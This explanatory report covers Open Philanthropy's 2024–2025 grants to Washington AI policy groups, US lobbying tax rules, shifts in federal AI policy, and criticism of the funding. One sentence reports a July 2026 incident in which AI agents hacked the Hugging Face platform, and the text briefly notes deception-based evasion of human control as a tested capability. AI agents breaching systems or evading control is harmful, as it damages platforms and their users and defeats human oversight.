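# Open Philanthropy's Washington AI policy grants, 2024 to 2025, and the dispute over them

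## The funder and federal AI policy from 2023 to 2025

Open Philanthropy, which took the name Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025, is a philanthropic adviser and funder based in San Francisco. In 2024 and 2025 it was a leading funder of US think tanks, fellowships and advocacy groups that work on catastrophic risks from artificial intelligence, such as a pandemic engineered with an AI system's help or a powerful system that its developers can no longer control. Critics in the press, the AI industry and the Trump administration objected to this giving and to the influence they believed it bought. The dispute is partly about how the money moves and partly about federal AI policy, which reversed direction midway through the period.

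### Who pays and who recommends

Most of the money comes from Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook and the software company Asana. Their foundation, Good Ventures, had no employees, according to Open Philanthropy's *Governance* page from before the rename. Open Philanthropy's staff investigated and recommended grants, and Good Ventures or another donor paid.

Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between Good Ventures and GiveWell, a charity research organisation, and became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). Tuna told Stanford PACS, Stanford University's philanthropy research centre, that most people had advised the couple to follow their passions, which "didn't get us very far". So instead of hiring staff at the foundation, they built a separate research body that other donors could also use.

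The separation is formal, but the main donors, Tuna and Moskovitz, help govern the organisation that advises them. The company that employs the grantmaking staff had a board of four: Tuna as chair, Moskovitz, GiveWell's Elie Hassenfeld and Open Philanthropy's chief executive, Alexander Berger. Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure* page lists the same four after the rename. In Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025), the funder's communications director wrote that for most of its history it had worked "primarily as outsourced staff for Good Ventures".

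In its press release on the rename, Coefficient Giving (2025) put its total giving since 2014 at more than $4 billion. Donors other than Good Ventures supplied over $100 million in 2024 and more than twice that in 2025 up to November. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that this outside money went mostly to global health, so the AI policy grants probably still depended heavily on Tuna and Moskovitz.

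Grants also come from sources other than Good Ventures. Some go through donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a sponsoring charity that let a donor give without being named in the recipient's public filings. Others come from the Open Philanthropy Action Fund (now the Coefficient Giving Action Fund), which can fund different things than Good Ventures because it has a different tax status.

### What tax law lets each group do in Congress

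Most of the organisations in this report fall into two categories under US tax law, each named after a paragraph of the tax code. A 501(c)(3) is a charity. It may do some lobbying, but it risks its tax exemption if lobbying becomes a substantial part of its work. The IRS, the federal tax agency, considers a group to be lobbying when it contacts legislators or their staff to support or oppose legislation, or urges the public to do so. Educational meetings and materials do not count. Attempts to persuade an executive agency do not count either, because "legislation" here means the acts of Congress, state legislatures and similar bodies.

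A charity can choose to have its lobbying judged by a dollar limit instead of the vague word "substantial." The IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity* sets the limit at 20 percent of the first $500,000 that a charity spends on its exempt purposes, with the rate falling in steps to 5 percent on further spending and a cap of $1 million a year. A think tank that spends $5 million a year may use $400,000 of it for lobbying, while one that spends $50 million may use $1 million, or 2 percent. A charity that exceeds its limit pays a 25 percent tax on the excess, and it can lose its exemption if it lobbies excessively over a four-year period.

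A 501(c)(4), or social welfare group, has no such ceiling. The IRS allows it to lobby as its sole or primary activity, provided the legislation relates to its programmes. It may also take some part in election campaigns, which a charity may not do. Donors generally cannot deduct gifts to a 501(c)(4) from their taxable income. The public normally cannot identify large donors to either a charity or a social welfare group from its tax return, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)*.

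Private foundations such as Good Ventures face a tighter rule than either. A foundation that spends money on lobbying owes tax on that spending (IRS, *Private foundation taxable expenditures*). It may pay for discussion of broad social problems, even ones that Congress is working on, as long as the discussion does not address the merits of a specific bill (IRS, *Taxable expenditures*). It may also give a charity general support, which the charity can spend on its own priorities. If the foundation has not earmarked the grant for lobbying, it owes no tax even if the charity later spends the money on lobbying (IRS, *General support grants to public charities*). Good Ventures can therefore lawfully support an organisation that lobbies, as long as it does not direct the money to lobbying. The Action Fund, as a 501(c)(4), can directly fund advocacy on a particular bill.

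### Effective altruism and an early grant in Washington

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of helping others by using evidence and comparing causes. Parts of the movement prioritise catastrophic risks from AI because they reason that even a small reduction in the chance of such a disaster could do more good than most other uses of the same money. Open Philanthropy has long funded both EA organisations and AI safety work, and has continued to do so since its rename. Critics call policy funding from Open Philanthropy and other donors with ties to the movement "EA money".

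Open Philanthropy had been funding policy work in Washington for years before the dispute. Its best-known early grant, in January 2019, gave Georgetown University $55 million over five years to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank led by the former intelligence official Jason Matheny. Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy analyst, became CSET's director of strategy. In its public write-up of the grant, *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, Open Philanthropy argued that national security officials often cared too much about technological superiority and too little about accidents. It also worried that CSET might do harm by drawing regulators' attention to AI too early. Two further grants in 2021, of $8 million and $38.9 million, brought CSET's total to nearly $102 million.

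### Biden's order and its revocation

When 2024 began, federal policy on advanced AI rested on *Executive Order 14110*, signed by President Joe Biden on 30 October 2023. Its main effect on the largest developers was a reporting requirement. Biden gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to require companies to keep the government informed about any "dual-use foundation model" they were training or planned to train. The order defined these as broadly capable models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, automating cyberattacks, and evading human control by deception.

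Companies had to report how they protected the training process, who held the model's weights (the numbers that determine its outputs) and how they guarded them, and the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail or do harm. Until Commerce set a more precise definition, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or more than 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10²⁰ operations a second had to report those as well. At that capacity, a cluster would take about eleven and a half days to perform 10²⁶ operations. None of these provisions required a licence or gave the government power to stop a release.

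For people working on AI policy in Washington, the order created a lot of agency work with deadlines. The Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had 270 days to help write guidelines for red-teaming. The Energy Department had the same time to plan its own tools for testing models, and Biden told it to consult civil society and outside evaluators as appropriate. He also wanted to make it easier for AI specialists to enter government, as policy fellowships do. Because all of this took place inside executive agencies, a charity could give as much advice as it liked without using any of its lobbying allowance.

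President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The revocation is one of 78 entries in a list of Biden-era actions in the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025), whose statement of purpose does not mention AI. Three days later, the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025) set a new policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Its text uses the word "safe" only once, in the title of Biden's order. Trump told his advisers to review everything that agencies had done under Biden's order, and told agencies to suspend, revise or rescind whatever obstructed the new policy. He gave the advisers 180 days to produce an action plan.

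Policy groups lost the legal basis for nearly fifteen months of work, but agencies could keep any measure that the review did not find inconsistent with the new policy. The groups' audience was now the handful of White House advisers who controlled the drafting, and the stated goal was close to the "single-minded pursuit of technological superiority" that Open Philanthropy had warned against in 2019. Anyone who wanted the government to keep testing models for dangerous abilities had good reason to present the testing as a matter of national security.

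### The moratorium vote and the Action Plan

Many state legislatures had meanwhile taken up AI. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on the largest models, but the governor vetoed it. In 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into Trump's budget bill, and the House passed the bill. The lawyer Omer Tene estimated in *Federal AI Moratorium Dies on the Vine* that the moratorium would have halted more than 1,000 state bills. According to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025), Microsoft and Meta treated the measure as a top priority, and White House advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios supported it.

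The opposition came from both parties. Seventeen Republican governors wrote to congressional leaders asking them to remove the provision, Government Technology reported. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, was worried about state laws on child safety and privacy. She first agreed to a compromise with Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who led the Senate effort for the moratorium, that would have cut the pause to five years and exempted some state laws. The deal then collapsed, and Blackburn joined Democrats in an amendment to strike the moratorium altogether, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now*. The amendment passed 99 to 1 on 1 July. The office of Maria Cantwell, its Democratic co-sponsor, celebrated the result in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming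 99-1 Vote*.

That margin overstates how strongly senators opposed the moratorium. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted no, so Cruz voted to strike his own provision once he had lost. The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025) gives the Republican rebels' reasons as deepfakes, jobs and states' rights, and does not list catastrophic risk among them.

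Asking a senator to vote against the moratorium legally counted as lobbying, unlike policy groups' efforts to influence agency guidelines. Charities had to count it toward their lobbying limits, while 501(c)(4) groups could spend freely on it. The vote also left states able to regulate AI developers at a time when the federal government had little interest in doing so.

The administration published its plan on 23 July, three weeks after the vote. Much of the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) concerns deregulation, adoption and exports. It criticizes Biden's order for having "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime", and advises agencies to consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" when they award AI funding and to limit that funding if the state's rules might make it less effective. Axios, in *White House releases AI action plan* (2025), called the language on state funding a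 nod to what Cruz had attempted.

But the plan also contained much that people worried about catastrophic risk had reason to welcome. It stated that the inner workings of frontier systems "are poorly understood" and proposed research on interpretability (working out why a model produces a given output) and on methods of controlling AI systems. It recommended that NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation test frontier models for cyber, biological, chemical and nuclear dangers. It also proposed an enforced requirement, rather than a voluntary promise, that institutions with federal science funding buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and customers. Biden had imposed a reporting duty on frontier developers, whereas the plan offered them partnership in testing. Policy groups could again point to official tasks that needed technical expertise, but these were recommendations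 to agencies and did not bind any AI company.

### The December order against state laws

Congress had refused to block state AI laws, so Trump tried to do it by executive order. He signed *Executive Order 14365* on 11 December 2025, about three weeks after Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving. The order gave the Attorney General 30 days to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" ones. States with laws on the list would lose access to part of their remaining federal broadband money, as far as the law allowed, and agencies were to consider attaching similar conditions to other grants.

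Commerce was to include in the list any state laws that might force AI developers to disclose information in violation of the Constitution, including the First Amendment's protection of speech. This was a marked change from 2023, when the federal government itself ordered the largest developers to disclose information. Trump did not rule out a federal disclosure rule, and told the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission to open a proceeding on whether to adopt one, but the stated purpose included overriding conflicting state requirements.

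Only a court or an act of Congress can strike down a state law, so Trump's executive order also asked his advisers to draft a bill for a single national framework. AI policy groups therefore turned back to Congress, where they had to follow the lobbying rules. Trump told his advisers that the bill should not override state laws on child safety, on data centres and computing infrastructure, or on how states buy and use AI themselves, and he left room to add other topics later. The child safety exemption answered one of Blackburn's objections from the summer, but there was no exemption for state laws on catastrophic risk.

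## What the funder paid for and why

Open Philanthropy began funding AI safety in 2015, when the field was tiny and ChatGPT was seven years away. In 2016 it saw at least a 10 percent chance that "transformative AI", which would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, would arrive by 2036. Alexander Berger, its chief executive, and Emily Oehlsen, who oversees its work on global catastrophic risks, tell this history in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, one of three essays in which the funder explained itself in 2025. They thought AI would most likely turn out well, but Open Philanthropy spent most of its AI money on preventing the worst outcomes.

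### Weak incentives and few donors

Berger and Oehlsen argue that AI companies will spend less on safety than would be best for society. A company that makes its model safer pays the whole cost, while everyone shares the benefit, including competitors and people who never buy the product. Competition makes this worse, because a company that stops to run more tests may lose ground to one that does not. Berger and Oehlsen report in *Why We Fund Both Progress and Safety* that many current and former employees of leading AI companies feel trapped in "regretful racing," in which they would rather go slower but see their rivals speeding ahead. The two argue that companies neglect information security as a result, because protecting a model from a hostile state's hackers takes up time that researchers could spend on making it more capable.

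Governments can sometimes correct this kind of failure. No single company or country had a reason to stop making chlorofluorocarbons, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, until governments acted together. But Berger and Oehlsen thought governments had responded too slowly to AI, and they did not expect voters to press for more. They wrote that global, unprecedented risks "don't have a large natural market or democratic constituency" and concluded that donors should step in.

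The funder also argued that very few donors had done so. In a footnote to Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals* on AI governance, from July 2024, its staff estimated that all philanthropy motivated by catastrophic AI risk was probably less than $200 million a year. They compared this with the roughly $10 billion that philanthropists gave to climate work in 2022, at least fifty times as much, though they were unsure how comparable the two figures were. By October 2025 the funder was using a smaller ratio. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) estimated that climate philanthropy in 2023, at $9 billion to $15 billion, was about 20 times what AI safety and security received in 2024. That implies $450 million to $750 million for AI, more than twice the earlier figure. Both AI estimates are for 2024, so growth cannot explain the difference. The funder must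 have revised its figure or counted more kinds of work. Either amount is small compared with capital spending on AI data centres, which passed $200 billion that year.

A field's small size is not enough reason to fund it, since the extra money might achieve nothing. In its October essay, the funder argued that the danger had become easier to study and that its earlier grants had produced useful things. OpenAI's GPT-5 had reached the company's own "High" threshold for biological and chemical misuse. Open Philanthropy had paid for Cybench, a set of hacking tasks that evaluators now run on frontier models before release. Berger went further in Semafor's *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* in September 2026, saying that the early bets on AI "look quite prescient". Semafor's example was Redwood Research, which the funder had supported from early on and gave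 $36 million in November 2025. OpenAI brought Redwood in to analyse a July 2026 incident in which AI agents hacked the developer platform Hugging Face. This is good evidence for the technical grants, but it has little bearing on the money spent in Washington.

The market-failure argument doesn't determine which laws Congress should pass. Luke Muehlhauser, who directs the funder's AI governance and policy programme, asked in 2020 whether tighter regulation in the US and Europe would reduce catastrophic risk, or increase it by favouring countries with lower safety standards. Because of that uncertainty, the funder put its early money into academic research, new institutions and training. By 2025 it was more willing to take sides. Berger and Oehlsen wrote that governments could and should already be doing more. Their examples of valuable work included two proposals to make large developers adopt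 safety and security practices, the bipartisan Preserving American Dominance in AI Act in Congress and SB 53 in California. They were "typically skeptical" of regulation that would do little about the worst risks, and often found rules aimed at smaller harms too restrictive.

Open Philanthropy also said that it deliberately funded people who disagreed with it and with each other, and it denied having any "institutional view" on AI. Its best example is its funding of research on biological weapons. One group of grantees found that language models could help people with little or no laboratory training develop new pathogens. Another grantee, the RAND Corporation, a large research organisation that advises the US government on security, found that the models of the time did not substantially raise the risk of a biological attack. The studies tested somewhat different conditions, but RAND's result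 did not support Open Philanthropy's worries about AI and pandemics, and Open Philanthropy kept funding RAND.

The donor's identity also matters in policy work, as it does not for, say, malaria nets. In the October essay, Coefficient Giving said that right-of-centre groups benefit from having recognisably right-of-centre donors, and that some conservative groups "may not be a good fit for Good Ventures". Many of its top grantees wanted no more than a minority of their money to come from one source, so a dollar from someone else could allow them to accept about another dollar from Good Ventures. In its pitch to prospective donors, the funder said it could typically offer them grants two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' own marginal giving in AI safety, a sign that the field relied heavily on the couple behind Good Ventures.

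### The request for proposals

The July 2024 call was open to anyone in any country, including people working at companies or on their own. Open Philanthropy wanted proposals in six subject areas:

- technical AI governance, such as tests of models, security for model weights and oversight of computing power;
- policy development, meaning government proposals detailed enough for policymakers to debate and carry out;
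- frontier company policy, meaning practices that leading developers could adopt or that a law could require, such as outside audits;
- international AI governance, including cooperation between the main states;
- law, including liability and antitrust;
- strategic analysis and threat modelling, which asks how AI might cause a catastrophe and how soon.

Open Philanthropy required all the AI policy work it funded to relate to catastrophic risk. That probably ruled out most work on deepfakes or jobs, two of the issues that influenced Republican senators in the moratorium vote a year later.

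Within these areas, applicants could propose a research project, a training or mentorship programme, general support for an existing organisation, or other work, such as a conference or a database of AI incidents. One of the funder's examples of training was the Horizon Institute for Public Service's fellowship, which places people with technical expertise in government offices.

Staff judged applications on six criteria. At first they looked mainly at the applicant's theory of change (a plausible account of how the work would make a catastrophe less likely or less severe), track record and strategic judgment. Later they also weighed the project's risks, cost-effectiveness and scale. Staff told applicants that familiarity with the thinking behind the funder's AI grants "will likely improve" their chances, and gave them a reading list that included *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*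 Staff also expected many strong applicants to disagree with them.

An application began with an expression of interest, a form meant to take an hour at most. Most applicants would hear back within a week, and nearly all within three. Those who passed wrote a full proposal, which the funder expected to take two to six hours, and waited up to three more weeks to learn whether staff would investigate the grant. If staff investigated, one of them worked with the applicant on the proposal and the final budget. If they liked the result, the money could come from Good Ventures or from one of more than 20 other philanthropists who had asked to hear about grant opportunities. These other donors would probably give over $50 million to the field in 2024, but they turned down most of the grants the funder recommended.

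A first grant was usually $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years, and could be renewed at a larger scale if the work went well. General support was harder to get. Staff wanted an organisation's plans to stay close to what it had already done successfully, and told groups that were changing direction to apply for a project grant. The funder was therefore most willing to give unrestricted money when it could roughly predict how the recipient would use it.

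The call drew more applications than the staff could handle. On 16 October 2024 Open Philanthropy announced that it would keep the call open but reject some proposals it would previously have taken further. The later version of the page, Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals*, added that the funder was nonpartisan and welcomed proposals "from across the political spectrum". The funder closed the call on 25 January 2026. It said it expected to give more to AI governance that year, but wanted its staff to spend more time identifying gaps themselves and finding ways to fill them.

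That change gives the funder more say over what people work on, a danger Berger seemed aware of. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), he praised staff who take responsibility for a whole problem but warned against "thinking we have all the answers" and treating grantees "almost like subcontractors".

### Three forms of grant

Open Philanthropy could award much of the Washington money without the open call. It told existing grantees to contact the staff member who had handled their last grant, and several of the largest recipients were existing grantees. The form of the grant determined how much freedom they had.

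RAND received the least restricted kind of grant, which its president, Jason Matheny, could spend as he chose. Matheny had earlier led CSET, the Georgetown think tank launched with a 2019 grant from Open Philanthropy. According to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research (2024)*, the funder gave him $2.5 million in April 2024 because it was impressed by his record at CSET, in the White House and at IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research arm. Matheny put the money into a technology policy training programme and a research fund for policymakers' questions. Open Philanthropy gave $5 million on the same terms in July. Open Philanthropy says it gave $6 million in August, which Matheny assigned to RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center.

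Still, the funder must have had a fair idea of where such money would go. In October 2023 Matheny divided a $10.5 million gift among the training programme, RAND's graduate school, a new centre for China studies and the research fund, according to Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*. In May 2025 he received another $2.5 million and chose the same four uses, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)*.

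RAND's largest gift of the period was $10 million over three years, received in September 2025 and earmarked for Canary, a project to test AI systems for dangerous capabilities and share the findings with policymakers. The funder's description survives in Longterm Wiki's *RAND — AI Evaluation and Testing*, a copy of the funder's database entry. Canary is a joint effort with METR, a nonprofit that develops tests of what AI systems can do. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) reported that about $38 million had been raised for Canary through the Audacious Project, a donor collaborative, including about $17 million for METR. It is unclear whether Open Philanthropy's $10 million is part of that total or additional to it.

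General support also leaves spending decisions to the recipient, but it funds an organisation rather than one leader's priorities. One recipient is the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank whose researchers work on AI standards, international governance and the control of computing power. It received $3,011,895 in January 2024 for salaries and other running costs, according to Good Ventures' *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy*. Good Ventures' *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy — General Support (April 2024)* lists another $828,049 for the same purposes. Good Ventures' *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy — General Support (2025)* lists a further $11,510,081 over two years, or about $5.8 million a year, compared with $3.8 million for the two 2024 grants combined.

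In August 2024, Open Philanthropy recommended $3 million over two years in general support for Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy organisation, and the same amount for its sister charity, the Center for Responsible Innovation (CRI), which does policy research, education and "issue promotion". In such a pair, the charity can do the research and teaching while the advocacy group lobbies without the spending limit that applies to charities. Each grant works out at $1.5 million a year, which is within the usual range for a first grant, but the combined $3 million a year is above it.

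SeedAI, another AI policy nonprofit, received $1,610,178 in March 2025. This was also general support, although Open Philanthropy's *SeedAI — General Support* mentions the group's work on AI testing and on speeding up technologies that reduce risk. A separate $1.5 million grant to SeedAI shows more about what the funder wanted in Washington. According to Good Ventures, it was for senior operations staff, events and a "policy shop" that would develop policy and answer policymakers' requests.

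Project grants give the recipient the least choice in how to spend the money. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a foreign policy think tank, received $443,732 over two years for research led by Matt Sheehan on international AI governance and frontier AI companies. Good Ventures' *Carnegie Endowment for International Peace — AI Governance Research (2025)* identifies it as a grant from the open call. At about $222,000 a year, it was close to the bottom of the funder's preferred range. The Institute for Security and Technology received $240,597, according to Open Philanthropy, to study why controls on AI chip exports fail. In *IST Launching AI Chip Export Control Initiative with Support from Open Philanthropy*, the institute promised a plan for several agencies to enforce the controls together. Some projects are defined more broadly. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS),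 a national security think tank, received $8,324,325 over three years for what Good Ventures described as "work related to artificial intelligence policy and governance", which restricts CNAS to AI but leaves it plenty of choice within that field.

### The grants side by side

| Date | Recipient | Amount | Term | Purpose | Listed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | IAPS | $3,011,895 | Not stated | Salaries and running costs | Good Ventures |
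| April 2024 | IAPS | $828,049 | Not stated | Salaries and running costs | Good Ventures |
| April 2024 | RAND | $2,500,000 | Not stated | President's discretion: training and research fund | Good Ventures |
| July 2024 | RAND | $5,000,000 | Not stated | President's discretion: several initiatives | Open Philanthropy |
| August 2024 | RAND | $6,000,000 | Not stated | President's discretion: Technology and Security Policy Center | Open Philanthropy |
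| August 2024 | ARI | $3,000,000 | 2 years | General support | Open Philanthropy |
| August 2024 | CRI | $3,000,000 | 2 years | General support | Open Philanthropy |
| Early 2025 | Institute for Security and Technology | $240,597 | Not stated | AI chip export controls | Open Philanthropy |
| March 2025 | SeedAI | $1,610,178 | Not stated | General support | Open Philanthropy |
| April 2025 | IAPS | $11,510,081 | 2 years | General support | Good Ventures |
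| April 2025 | Carnegie Endowment | $443,732 | 2 years | International AI governance research | Good Ventures |
| May 2025 | RAND | $2,500,000 | Not stated | President's discretion: training, graduate school, China centre, research fund | Good Ventures |
| June 2025 | CNAS | $8,324,325 | 3 years | AI policy and governance | Good Ventures |
| September 2025 | RAND | $10,000,000 | 3 years | Canary: AI evaluation and testing | Longterm Wiki |

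These grants come to about $58 million, of which RAND received $26 million and IAPS $15.4 million. Recipients will spend some of the money as late as 2028, so the total doesn't measure spending over two years. The funder also supported groups whose work only partly concerns Washington. In early 2025 Open Philanthropy listed $2.32 million for Global Shield's advocacy on global catastrophic risks. It also recommended $400,000 over two years for the Effective Institutions Project, which advises other donors and does research and outreach on AI governance. All these grants are modest compared with the funder's technical research grants, which rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, according to Coefficient Giving.

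CNAS's grants show most clearly how funding grew, because both were for three years and had the same stated purpose. Good Ventures' *Center for a New American Security — Work on AI Governance* lists the July 2022 grant at $5,149,398, a figure revised in April 2024, or about $1.7 million a year. The June 2025 grant is worth about $2.8 million a year, 62 percent more before adjusting for inflation. It arrived just as the first grant's term was ending, so it was in effect a larger renewal, made five months after Trump revoked Biden's order.

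## The case against the funder's money in AI policy

The national press had reported objections to Open Philanthropy's money before the organization made any of the grants in the table. The objections came from two opposing camps. Researchers who study bias, privacy and misinformation wanted Congress to regulate AI companies more tightly, and said the money was drawing lawmakers' attention to distant dangers instead. Investors, technology companies and later the Trump administration wanted less regulation, and said a few donors were paying to make it look as if the public demanded more.

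### Distant risks and present harms

Politico published the fullest account of the researchers' complaint in October 2023, in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, feared that lawmakers preoccupied with human extinction would neglect AI's existing effects on privacy, copyright and the spread of misinformation. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who helped write the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, doubted that Congress could attend to both. He said people in the field sensed that "we get one shot" before Congress lost interest.

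A Washington researcher on AI and biosecurity told Politico, in *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, that people heard about existential risk so often that many now took it for granted, often on little evidence. The researcher asked for anonymity to avoid losing funding. One unnamed source is weak evidence about Congress, but the request suggests that some people in the field thought open criticism would lose them funding.

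Raji also worried about licensing, expecting that only a few companies could meet the terms of a licence and that it would protect them from competition. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley had proposed requiring companies to get a government licence to work on advanced AI, and prominent people at think tanks funded by Open Philanthropy favoured licensing. At RAND, which also contributed to Biden's order, Jeff Alstott wrote a detailed licensing proposal and said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers. He asked recipients to keep it off the public internet because, according to RAND, it was not yet final.

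Two of the likely winners, OpenAI and Anthropic, had ties to the funder. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, a year after OpenAI's Sam Altman led a $50 million investment in Moskovitz's company Asana. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic in 2021. Muehlhauser sat on Anthropic's board, and Holden Karnofsky, the funder's former chief executive, was married to Anthropic's president.

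Moskovitz told Politico that he would put any return on his Anthropic investment back into philanthropy. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, said that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in the company and that the OpenAI money was a grant for safety work. He also argued that rules for frontier models would burden the richest developers and so help smaller ones, which would be exempt. Moskovitz's promise is a good answer to the charge of greed, but Raji's argument does not depend on the donors' motives, because an expensive licence would keep small firms out whatever Moskovitz wanted.

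Raji described her side as badly outmatched. Weeks later, ten foundations including Ford and Open Society pledged at least $200 million for the responsible use of AI, as Beasley (2023) reported in *Major foundations form $200M funding coalition for ethical AI use*. Open Philanthropy had given $330 million to work on extreme AI risks by 2023, according to Campos and Schiff in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*. Raji was probably right about the balance of money when she spoke, but her side's position was less hopeless than she made it sound.

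### The Horizon fellowship

Politico's main example was the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Its co-founder, Remco Zwetsloot, had recruited staff for CSET and found it risky to hire engineers and scientists with no policy experience. Few programmes taught them policy work. Open Philanthropy housed his fellowship at first because he had no charity of his own, and provided almost $3 million for the 2022 class, he told The Chronicle of Philanthropy in *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023).

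Horizon values ability and knowledge of a technology more than formal credentials and does not require policy experience, according to *2026 Horizon Fellowship*. Fellows first spend about ten weeks learning how policymaking works, part-time and mostly online. They then talk to possible host offices, and if both sides agree, Horizon funds a full-time placement of one or two years. In 2023 most fellows had a base salary of $105,000, while junior fellows, mostly recent graduates, got $70,000. Zwetsloot did not want to pay so much that he attracted people who would later refuse a government salary. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which recommends the group to donors, says that Horizon has made more than 50 placements and that every fellow who finished stayed in policy or public service.

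The placements of Horizon fellows alarmed critics. Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer's three chief allies on AI legislation, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal's fellow had come directly from OpenAI. Other fellows worked at the Pentagon, the State Department, the House Science Committee and RAND. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said that fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has a policy interest. David Skaggs, a former chair of the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure of the fellows' backers.

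Zwetsloot replied that Horizon had no policy goals, did not test applicants for their beliefs about AI risk and did not direct fellows to particular offices. Heinrich's office said its fellow worked under senior aides, and Young's said its fellow had little to do with AI policy. Blumenthal's spokesperson would not say whether his fellow was working on the licensing plan.

Levine said that Open Philanthropy had taken no active part in choosing, training or placing fellows, even in the first year. However, Politico found a document, last updated in August 2022, in which the funder wrote that the fellowship would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks. The funder added that candidates did not need any particular worldview. Horizon may not need to test for beliefs anyway, because the 2026 fellowship was advertised on an effective altruism website, whose readers are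 much more likely than most engineers to worry about AI catastrophe.

Horizon's finances are harder to defend than its selection process. Zwetsloot told the Chronicle in November 2023 that Open Philanthropy was always meant to be one of several funders, and the magazine named two others, the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund and the Maurice Amado Foundation. But Good Ventures gave Horizon $11.8 million that year, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. That is more than four times what Horizon spent in its first year as an independent nonprofit. The Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which manages donor-advised funds, has contributed millions more on behalf of unnamed donors. Zwetsloot did not answer when Politico asked what share of Horizon's funding came from Open Philanthropy.

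In 2025 the Examiner, a conservative publication, raised a different worry from Raji's. It reported that two of Horizon's profiles of its fellows mentioned work on export controls, which limit sales of advanced chips to China and which many effective altruists support. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, had hosted a fellow and then introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would make chipmakers serve American customers before foreign ones. His office did not say whether the fellow had helped. The timing is weak evidence of the fellow's influence, because national security hawks tend to favour export controls too. The Examiner also counted nine Horizon fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, and a source close to Horizon told it that some fellows had published essays against apocalyptic claims about AI. Horizon said that its hosts alone decided what fellows worked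 on.

### California's SB 1047

Investors and technology companies made their case against the money mainly in California, where State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in early 2024. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down completely, and adopt a written safety protocol. The developer could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a biological or nuclear weapon and cyberattacks on infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. Developers would need an outside audit every year from 2026, and the state's Attorney General could sue those who broke the law.

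These duties went well beyond the reporting Biden had ordered, but the March version of Wiener's bill was stricter. It would have required developers to determine before training whether they could rule out dangerous capabilities, and to certify the answer under penalty of perjury (California Senate Judiciary Committee, *SB 1047 (Wiener)*, 2024).

In California, outside groups can "sponsor" a bill, which means they promote it and often help write it. SB 1047 had three sponsors: Encode Justice, Economic Security California Action and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. The bill's link to Open Philanthropy was through the last of these, the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research and advocacy charity led by Dan Hendrycks. Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)* lists a $5.16 million grant to CAIS in November 2022 and three other grants, for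 a total of about $12.5 million.

The dates weaken the charge. The last grant, $1.87 million in October 2023, was an "exit grant" to cover about a year of operations, according to Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — Exit Grant (October 2023)* (2023). The funder was therefore withdrawing from CAIS before Wiener introduced his bill, although its money was probably still covering some of the charity's expenses during the fight. All four grants went to the charity and none to the lobbying arm. Encode Justice later received $250,000 from another donor with a strong interest in existential risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Encode* (2025) dates that grant to four months after the veto.

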